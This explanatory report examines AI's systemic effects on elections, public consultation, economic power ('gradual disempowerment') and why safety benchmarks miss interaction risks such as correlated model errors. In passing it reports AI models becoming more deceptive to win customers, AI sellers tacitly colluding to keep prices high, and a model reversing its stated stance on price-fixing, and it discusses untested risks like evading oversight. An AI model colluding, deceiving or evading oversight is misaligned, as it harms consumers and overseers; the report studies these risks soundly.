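These results rule out the idea that deepfakes decide elections by themselves, but they cannot show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. The best guess is still that the effect was small, because political ads of any kind change few votes and using AI to make them does not give people a new reason to watch.

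Chatbots are a newer channel. About half of American adults use them, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. McQue reports that chatbots gave wrong answers about voting and sometimes recommended candidates. More encouragingly, chatbots consistently rejected popular election conspiracies when the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested whether they would endorse them. However, Ahmed says that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

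Fakes can also do harm without winning votes. In January 2024, phone calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The calls were cheap to make, but investigators in several states had to work out who was behind them. Experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) fear that voters will start to doubt genuine recordings, which would help any politician whose misconduct was recorded.

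### When writing to the government takes no effort

Writing to a public office takes effort, which has long limited the number of letters and shown how much their writers care. Suppose a town plans to close a clinic that matters greatly to 200 residents and slightly to 5,000. If a letter takes an evening to write, perhaps 100 of the first group and 50 of the second will send one, so two-thirds of the letters come from people who badly need the clinic. If an AI assistant can write a good letter in a minute, the town might receive 180 letters from the first group and 1,500 from the second. The council hears from many more residents, which is good for democracy, but only about one letter in nine comes from someone who badly needs the clinic, and all the letters are equally eloquent.

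Real people sent all of these letters, so checking identities would not solve the problem. A council could ask residents how the closure would affect them, but an AI assistant can help them answer that too.

The number of submissions can also overwhelm an office quite suddenly. Suppose that an agency can handle an average of 100 submissions a day, one at a time, and that they arrive at random and vary in how long they take. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a submission's arrival to its completion, in days, is

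T = 1 / (100 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

A 10% increase in submissions, from 90 to 99 a day, makes the wait ten times as long. At 100 or more a day, the wait grows without limit. With 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about 10 every day, so after 250 working days about 2,500 submissions are waiting and a new one takes roughly 25 days. If worried applicants then submit everything twice, the delay gets worse.

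By the same formula, agencies could shorten waits by increasing their capacity. If the agency facing 99 submissions a day could handle 109 instead of 100, the average time would fall back to a tenth of a day. If AI doubled both the arrivals, from 90 to 180, and the agency's capacity, from 100 to 200, people would wait half as long as before. But software that sorts submissions also influences who gets heard, and its mistakes may mostly affect people who write in an unusual way.

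People can flood government agencies with requests and comments without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules, and New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million of the fake comments with simple software.

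AI makes such comments harder to recognise. In 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-care proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments on the proposal. People who later tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments, so this was a demonstration rather than an attack.

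The best-documented problem in courts is invented precedent. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. ChatGPT can invent a precedent in seconds, but opposing lawyers and the judge then have to spend time searching for it. These filings show that AI can add to a court's work on each case, but not how many extra cases it has brought.

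An overloaded agency may respond by demanding more complicated forms or charging for faster handling. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers favour people with money, time or professional help. An assistant that helps poorer citizens write to the government could therefore make it harder for them to get an answer.

### Other ways to hear from citizens

Governments can also stop treating the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. On some consultation platforms, people vote on short statements, and the software identifies those that otherwise opposed groups both accept. Posting the same demand a thousand times has little effect there, although fake accounts could still distort the votes. A citizens' assembly is harder to flood with fake accounts because its organisers choose the members at random.

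AI can help such groups reach agreement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2024) in which a language model drafted group statements from participants' opinions. Participants preferred these statements to those written by human mediators.

Taiwan used this approach in 2024, when social media were full of deepfake ads of famous people promoting products. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for such deepfakes, unsigned ads to carry labels, and the government to slow down services that did not comply. None of these measures required officials to judge whether ordinary posts were true. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year.

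The case shows that a large group can deal with a technical subject quickly and that legislators may listen. The 94% is weaker evidence for assemblies, because the law may be responsible for most of it, and parliament could have passed that law without an assembly. The problem was also unusually easy to agree on, since hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, one of the draft's many co-authors, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met.

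Voters elsewhere have shown some interest in digital democracy. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of a 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo based on that idea, won 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026, according to *Synthetic political actors*.

An assembly can advise on a law, but it cannot decide a million benefit claims, and the agency that handles them has to accept claims from everyone entitled to make one. The agency could limit how many claims each person files, but it would need a way to check that applicants are real people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour digital credentials that prove this without revealing who the person is. These credentials would stop one person from posing as thousands, but they would not reduce the volume of claims from real people who have a good reason to write.

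## Can economic and political power reinforce each other beyond correction?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that society's remedies for these dangers could fail together, because AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. People seem able to correct problems in one of these areas through another. If AI pushes down wages, voters can demand higher taxes on its owners. If the owners buy political influence, journalists can expose them. If AI fills public debate with lies, lawmakers can regulate the companies that run it. The paper argues that losing influence in all three areas could lead to human extinction, even if no AI system ever rebels.

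### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
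3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

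Most of the argument rests on the influence people have because institutions need them. People can buy coffee because others want their work and pay for it, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, as the contrast with oil-funded rentier states suggests, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading it after they are gone.

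Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and committed genocide. But even the worst regimes depended on people, and the paper argues that those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that limit by making states less dependent on people.

The paper argues from incentives and does not estimate how likely the outcome is. In El and Zou's experiments, models trained to win customers became slightly more deceptive, which is modest evidence for the paper's claim that AI follows bad incentives. Its claims about a state that does without its citizens' work entirely have less support, because nobody can yet observe such a state.

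### Why the economy, culture and the state might not check one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one.

Institutions can influence each other for any purpose. For example, a manufacturer can lobby against a safety rule that a patients' group is lobbying for. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes to smoking. If AI made a few companies much richer than everyone else, they could use their profits to influence governments and the public too.

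Fixing a problem in one institution can also shift the burden to another. Suppose a worker who pays $10,000 a year in tax loses her job to AI, and the government starts paying her $30,000 a year from a tax on AI companies. She can still buy food, but she now relies on a government that no longer needs her taxes, so her security depends on keeping it responsive to people like her. Similarly, a government that gains the power to suppress AI propaganda could use that power against critics. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it easier for anyone who can manipulate public opinion to control policy.

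Finally, all three have incentives to adopt AI. Companies adopt it to cut costs, armies to keep up with rival armies, and lonely people for companionship. The ministry that might restrain the companies has its own reasons to automate, so the result can come about without anyone planning it.

The burden-shifting argument shows that a remedy creates a new dependence, not that the remedy fails. Norwegians depend on their government to manage an enormous oil fund, and so far it has managed the fund well. A self-reinforcing loop also need not cause unlimited losses. Suppose people lose 10 of their 100 points of influence over the economy. This costs them some political influence, which then costs them more economic influence. If each round of losses is 30% as large as the last, people lose 10 points, then 3, then 0.9, and the total never exceeds about 14. If each round is 110% as large, people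 have nothing left by the eighth round. A backlash that reduced the 110% to 80% would limit the total loss to 50 points.

Influence doesn't come in points, and nobody knows which of these percentages is closest to the truth. But the example shows that companies can turn money into political power and back again without gaining complete control, provided that people resist strongly enough. Kulveit and colleagues would need to establish that resistance would be too weak to prevent complete control.

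### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, even better than today, while their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a world to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence over the states around them.

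In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. This could happen even if their incomes rose. Suppose the economy grows 40-fold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 5%, with the rest going to businesses that AI runs for its own purposes. People's income doubles, so they can buy more of whatever AI makes cheaply. But the amount of land stays the same. If people and these businesses spend the same fraction of their income on land, people can afford only 5% of it, and food and housing may become scarce for them.

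Demand from AI companies has already raised the price of memory chips, a mild example of the same competition. But chipmakers can respond by building more factories, while the supply of land can barely grow.

The land example also leaves out who owns the land at the start. Its owners would become rich as its price rose, and a government could reserve enough of it for farms and homes. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute only if people sell what they own, never owned much, or lose the legal protection of their property. People who own little would depend almost entirely on political decisions, such as whether to reserve land.

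### When a loss becomes permanent

People's loss of influence might be irreversible because they would also lose their means of correcting a mistake. A government that had automated its factories, offices and police would have little to fear from strikes, tax boycotts or disobedient soldiers. A backlash that would succeed in the early years of automation might therefore fail later, even if many more people supported it.

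This is plausible for citizens facing a ruler who controls the AI, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole would lose control. If AI's owners kept it obedient, the result would be an oligarchy. That could be terrible for everyone else, but oligarchs quarrel, die and sometimes change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an AI-run economy might be too fast, large and complex for anyone to supervise, and that owners who insisted on close supervision would lose business to those who didn't.

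It is less clear why people couldn't use capable and honest AI to understand what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and act, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so become richer still. But the companies would have to win most of these contests, over many years and in many countries. The argument that permanent loss of influence would lead to extinction is weaker still. It requires AI-run businesses or states to take nearly all the resources that people need, even though a small fraction of a much larger economy could support everyone comfortably.

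Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest starting with ways to measure human influence.

### Slow adoption, conflict and reform

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will replace people in nearly everything. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and laws to slow AI down in the same way, and think more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI.

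Many forecasters also expect slow change. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in a spring 2026 survey, about 80% of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* thought that shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres, would limit growth. AI has advanced quickly since the spring, but building power plants and reorganising hospitals takes more than better models.

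Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not refute an argument about gradual change. The main disagreement is about supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep people in charge because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep people in charge will lose out to competitors that don't. Both could be right at different times, if supervision is profitable while AI is unreliable but becomes a disadvantage once AI rarely makes mistakes.

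In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection, which is that people fight back. Jedlička says that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make the danger worse, and that the society it describes slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But how people react depends on what they believe is coming. Just as the fear of a bank run can start one, a widespread fear of losing power to AI could lead people to prevent the loss. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

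Jedlička's criticism goes slightly too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts at correction and explain how they might backfire. But they say much more about why resistance might fail than about what has made it succeed. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because it includes the possibility of a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI causes serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

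Those who think institutions adapt can point to American railways. In the 1860s and 1870s, railway companies courted politicians with cheap shares and free travel. Farmers angry about freight charges then organised, and several Midwestern states capped the charges. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877, but in 1886 it stopped states from regulating journeys across state lines. Congress created a federal regulator the next year. The companies' money had bought them influence, but they could still be corrected, though it took many years.

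The railways did need farmers' freight and workers' labour, as Kulveit and colleagues could point out, but the farmers won mainly through votes and legislation, which people without jobs can use too. A better reply is that the farmers' success does not guarantee success against a faster and more general technology. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), the experts who signed July's open letter on AI and the economy wanted governments and technology leaders to create new institutions urgently, so they were not counting on existing ones to adapt unprompted. The signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

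### How much of the economy depends on AI

A government may hesitate to restrain an industry if the whole economy would suffer with it. In September 2026, the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about this dependence in its *Finance Panel*, a regular poll of more than 40 finance specialists. One question was whether the AI boom had made the economy and the stock market substantially more exposed to a single source of "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very damaging loss. Another was whether financing from suppliers such as Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, substantially increased the financial danger.

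In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, experts disagreed about whether risk had become more concentrated. Loretta Mester agreed that it had, because the big data-centre companies dominate stock indices and have taken on more debt. Steve Kaplan also agreed but thought the expected benefits easily justified the risk. John Cochrane disagreed, arguing that the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises.

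Darrell Duffie thought that supplier financing made the system more fragile through feedback between lenders and borrowers. Jonathan Parker thought it made the system less fragile, because losses would stay among technology companies instead of reaching banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was uncertain, noting that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

The panel was judging financial risk, so its answers are relevant to only one part of gradual disempowerment. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500 share index, depending on the definition. Many voters who own shares or have pension savings would therefore lose money if regulation hurt these companies. Owning part of the AI industry protects people against falling wages, but gives them a reason to oppose limits on the industry.

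So far the AI investment boom is large but not unprecedented. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies of similar breadth peaked at 2% to 5%. The industry's importance could shrink abruptly. The macroeconomists whom Econbrowser describes mostly expect no recession before 2029, but they name a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next one. A collapse would leave AI companies with less money to spend on politics, though they might also ask the government to rescue them.

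### Data centres on the ballot

The American dispute over data centres is a small test of whether companies' economic power protects them from voters. The companies have strong support in Washington, where President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to ease federal rules for data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. In a clip in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Trump said that any mayor or governor should want a data centre for the jobs and taxes. PBS's reporter added that data centres create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim.

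Reinforcement would begin when the promise of tax revenue gives politicians a reason to side with a company that wants to build a data centre. The company can then use money from the data centre to win over more politicians. Residents may pay part of the cost through their electricity bills. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) predicts that data centres will raise utility costs, create few jobs and meet local opposition.

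AI companies and their investors also fund campaigns directly, but they do not all want the same policies. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Their donations therefore partly offset each other on AI safety. The companies have more of a common interest in data centres, which they all need.

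Voters went against that interest almost everywhere they had a vote on it. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures in ten states proposed restrictions on data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and only one town sided with the industry. (Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counted 45.) More than half were in Ohio. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that five places in Ohio, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. OpenAI and Oracle's project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would use about 50 times that limit.

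Voters rejected data centers for mostly practical reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports worries about land use and local control.

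Opponents of data centres had already won elsewhere. In one Michigan city, hundreds of people protested and attended city meetings until the city's leaders voted down a data centre. One of the organisers, a pastor named Joanna Whaley, then won a primary for the state legislature against a supporter of data centres (Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*). In Festus, Missouri, voters removed the council members who had approved a $6 billion project. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue in Ohio's Senate race and beat a Republican he called "the face of data centers", though many other issues could explain that result.

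These are clear cases of correction, and they support Jedlička's point that people do not just watch a technology take over. The ballot results alone exaggerate the opposition, because measures tend to appear where opponents are organised. But the Gallup poll cited by the Washington Examiner found that 71% of people oppose building AI data centres in their area, with broad agreement between the parties.

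Port Washington shows how correction can come too late. City leaders offered tax breaks to attract the $15 billion project, and residents then voted by about two to one to require voter approval for such breaks in future. The new rule cannot affect the project that prompted it, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. Business groups have challenged the rule in court.

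The November votes have not visibly slowed the industry either. A month later, Econbrowser reported that the largest data-centre companies still planned to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. A company that cannot build in Piqua can try another town, and some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory. If enough places refuse, electricity and land will become scarcer and more expensive for AI companies, which would slow adoption as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If states or the federal government override the local bans, the companies will have used their support in higher levels of government to bypass local voters.

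Data centres are also unusually easy to oppose. They are large, noisy buildings that need permits from local officials, and residents can compare their electricity bills from before and after one opens. Nobody needs a permit to replace ten office workers with software or to let an AI system draft a regulation. The voters who restricted data centres also had all the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, because Ohio cannot yet run without their work and taxes.

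## Why do safety benchmarks miss these risks?

Many effects of AI on markets and governments can be hard to notice, so a test that gave early warning of them would be valuable. AI developers often test their models for safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. But benchmarks usually test one model at a time, whereas systemic risks arise from how many models, people and institutions affect one another.

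### What a benchmark needs

TruthfulQA, a typical benchmark, has about 800 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Every model gets the same questions, and a scoring rule compares each answer with a key. Another laboratory running the test should get much the same result. People also roughly agree that a higher score means the model repeats fewer popular falsehoods.

Systemic risks make all four requirements hard to meet. A pricing program's task isn't fixed, because it changes whenever a rival changes its price. Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour in Andon Labs' vending-machine games also varied with its rivals. A tester could use the same rivals in every test, but the score would apply only to markets with those rivals.

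Benchmarks that score answers one at a time miss these risks because each answer may be fine on its own. For example, every well-written letter to a public office deserves a high score, even if together the letters lengthen the queue until urgent cases go unanswered.

Benchmarks also miss these risks because no one can repeat the setting in which they arise. We cannot hold the same election twice, with and without a particular chatbot, and people may change their behaviour once they hear what a test predicted. Even tests of single models are less repeatable than they look. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks to one of OpenAI's models, both through the ChatGPT website and through the company's service for programmers. When they asked the same question three times, the model gave inconsistent answers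 to up to 21% of the questions, depending on the set-up. Turning on web search lowered its accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Unlike with an election, testers can deal with this by asking each question more times and reporting the set-up.

The meaning of the score is often unclear as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, contrast safety scores with temperatures, which have physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Nobody knows whether halving a model's toxicity score would halve the harm it does.

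### Ten banks and one bad loan

Suppose ten banks use AI to decide whom to lend to, and each bank's model wrongly approves 1% of borrowers who are hiding their debts. One such borrower applies to all ten banks. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten approve the borrower is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is practically zero. If all ten banks use the same model and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is 1%.

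| Banks that approve the bad loan | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 99% |
| One | 9.1% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 0.4% | 0% |
| All ten | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1% |
| Average number of banks | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each bank's model is right about 99% of these borrowers in both cases, so a benchmark that measures average accuracy gives both cases the same score. The average loss is also the same. When the banks share a model, at least one of them approves a bad loan only 1% of the time, compared with nearly 10% when they use separate models. But when only one bank makes a bad loan, it can usually absorb the loss, and if it cannot, its customers can borrow elsewhere. If all ten banks make the same mistake about many similar borrowers, they may all need rescuing at once.

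Real models will usually fall between these extremes, but even a small overlap in their errors is enough to remove most of the protection that ten separate models seem to offer. For example, if one dishonest borrower in 1,000 fools every model, and the models otherwise err independently, with each still making a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that all ten approve the loan is about 0.1%. That is 10<sup>17</sup> times as high as with fully independent errors.

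Banks might still choose the shared model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to compare the models' mistakes borrower by borrower.

### How often models make the same mistake

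*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) made this comparison for more than 350 models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, and two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

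Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A bank that switches suppliers may therefore gain less protection than it expects, and the benefit could shrink as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants at random. The 20% figure overstates the harm, though, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and rejecting them was not an error.

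Copies of a single model are even more alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured the correlation ρ between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is

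N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 between copies of a model, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are forty. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Ten models from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Part of the similarity came from training models to give answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use such training to make models more helpful and less harmful, so improving each model can make a group of them more fragile. However, Begin and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open models, and their questions were about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation.

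*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) suggests that figures like these may overstate how similar the models are, because two models can both fail a question just because it is hard. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that fall into it will look hard. Their method therefore cannot distinguish independent models from models so similar that it cannot detect their shared errors.

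The banks would lose the same amount for either reason. Switching some of them to other models would help if only one model would make the mistake, but not if the borrower would fool any model.

### What the existing tests cover

The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk under the AI Act. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of these appear in six public benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count towards both. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, all of which are central to fears about losing control of AI. None concerned collusion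 or conflict with other AI systems either.

The zeros are less alarming than they sound, because four of the six benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning and wouldn't be expected to cover risks such as price-fixing. One of these four, a collection of exam questions called MMLU, supplied 115,700 of the questions, although one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied uses only 14,042 of them. Prandi and colleagues also used a language model to sort the questions. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597, but it classified most factual exam questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement.

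The study also left out developers' private tests and tests by specialist groups such as METR. It is good evidence that the benchmarks developers commonly cite in public are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for those capabilities.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in a paper that first appeared in January 2026. They found that 81% covered only known risks such as toxic language, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail results, and 68% examined a single exchange with a model. A test with one exchange cannot detect a price war, because a seller needs at least one more round to punish a rival. Only two benchmarks tested for unanticipated dangers. One of these, LLMArena, does so by having several AI agents interact, which can reveal herding.

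The review assesses how researchers build tests, so it does not measure any effect on markets or democracy. But Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark that comes a little closer to measuring effects on society. They rated how well chatbots responded to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that the ChatGPT model's potential harm was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use it. Unlike an ordinary score, this estimate accounts for how many teenagers use a model, but it only adds up separate conversations. It would miss any harm that arose because users affected one another.

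EuroSafeAI's more ambitious Systemic Risk Index, released in September 2026, grades 18 models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) explains that the index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It groups them under the Code's four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Because models may have memorised the published questions, Emmerson and colleagues reword them and place them in realistic work settings. Users can choose between a model's average score and one based on its worst response to each item, which is 14 to 37 points lower.

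Every test in the index scores one model's answers, and none simulates a market or an election. Despite its name, the index therefore does not measure systemic risk that arises from interactions. Its tests of harmful manipulation are the most relevant to democracy. They include questions about a model's opinion of political leaders and whether it would accept the job of persuading people for an unethical purpose. The answers indicate how willing a model is to manipulate people, but not whether it would succeed.

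The loss-of-control grade depends on one set of multiple-choice questions. Some ask whether the model would side with other AI systems over the people running it, which is fairly close to asking whether it would collude. But a model's stated intentions are weak evidence of what it will do, as Claude Fable 5's reversal on price-fixing showed.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not fully measure systemic risk, but its users may not realise how incomplete it is. In a survey of 21 people who had tried it, 20 said they understood what the score represents, while only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

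### Is safety a property of the model?

Perhaps better benchmark questions would not help, because a model by itself is the wrong thing to test. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary urgent message from work, and the model that writes it has no information about the page behind the link. The model could therefore avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails at all. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences outside the model, such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites.

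In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks choosing where to put a safeguard takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any context. They also say that testing and training models is useful but not sufficient. They write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to several other kinds of failure.

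It seems to apply very strongly to systemic risks, though. A tester could at least show the model the page behind a phishing link. In the bank example, the missing information is which models the other nine banks use, and in the restaurant example it is what thousands of other diners will do. A developer may have no way to find this out before releasing a model.

Testing more than the model doesn't solve the problem either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that most risk modelling would assess a whole AI system, including its tools and interface, rather than the model alone. That is an improvement, but a test of one bank's complete lending software still covers only one of the ten systems.

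O'Keefe's point also holds, because changing a model can reduce a systemic risk. If preference training makes models' mistakes more alike, developers could look for a version that does this less. Even a plain instruction not to collude lowered prices in one of Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

### What tests of single models can contribute

A model-level evaluation, such as a benchmark, tests what a single AI model can do or tends to do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that these failures often take time to develop, so question-and-answer tests generally miss them. Model-level evaluations cannot predict the final outcome on their own, but they can still supply some of the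 numbers needed to estimate it.

The correlation of errors is the most promising measure because researchers can calculate it from answers they already have. A banking supervisor would also need to know which bank uses which model. Suppose ten banks use the same model, which wrongly approves a bad loan 1% of the time. The supervisor persuades five of them to switch to a second model that has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently. The chance that all ten approve the loan falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least five approve it rises from 1% to about 2%. If trouble at five banks is enough to cause a crisis, the switch makes a crisis more likely. The supervisor therefore needs to know how many failures the banking system can survive, which no test of a model can measure.

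Persuasiveness is harder to measure because the tests need human participants, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that it can be done. Measured persuasiveness is a property of the model in roughly O'Keefe's sense, since a developer can raise or lower it. To estimate the effect on an election, we would also need to know how many voters talk to the model and whether rival assistants persuade them in the opposite direction.

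Testers can measure a model's willingness to collude by putting it in a simulated market with other models. This test can at least identify models that need watching, such as Fable 5. A low score would be less informative, because a model that never proposes a cartel might still keep prices high silently, as the Claude sellers did in Lee's experiment.

### Disagreement about harm, and the appeal of easy tests

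Even with all these numbers, people would disagree about what counts as harm. Higher prices hurt shoppers but benefit shareholders, including some pensioners. A surge of appeals burdens a public office, but some come from people with a good case who would once have given up. Whoever combines these effects into a single score has to decide how much each one counts, and people who use the score may not notice those decisions.

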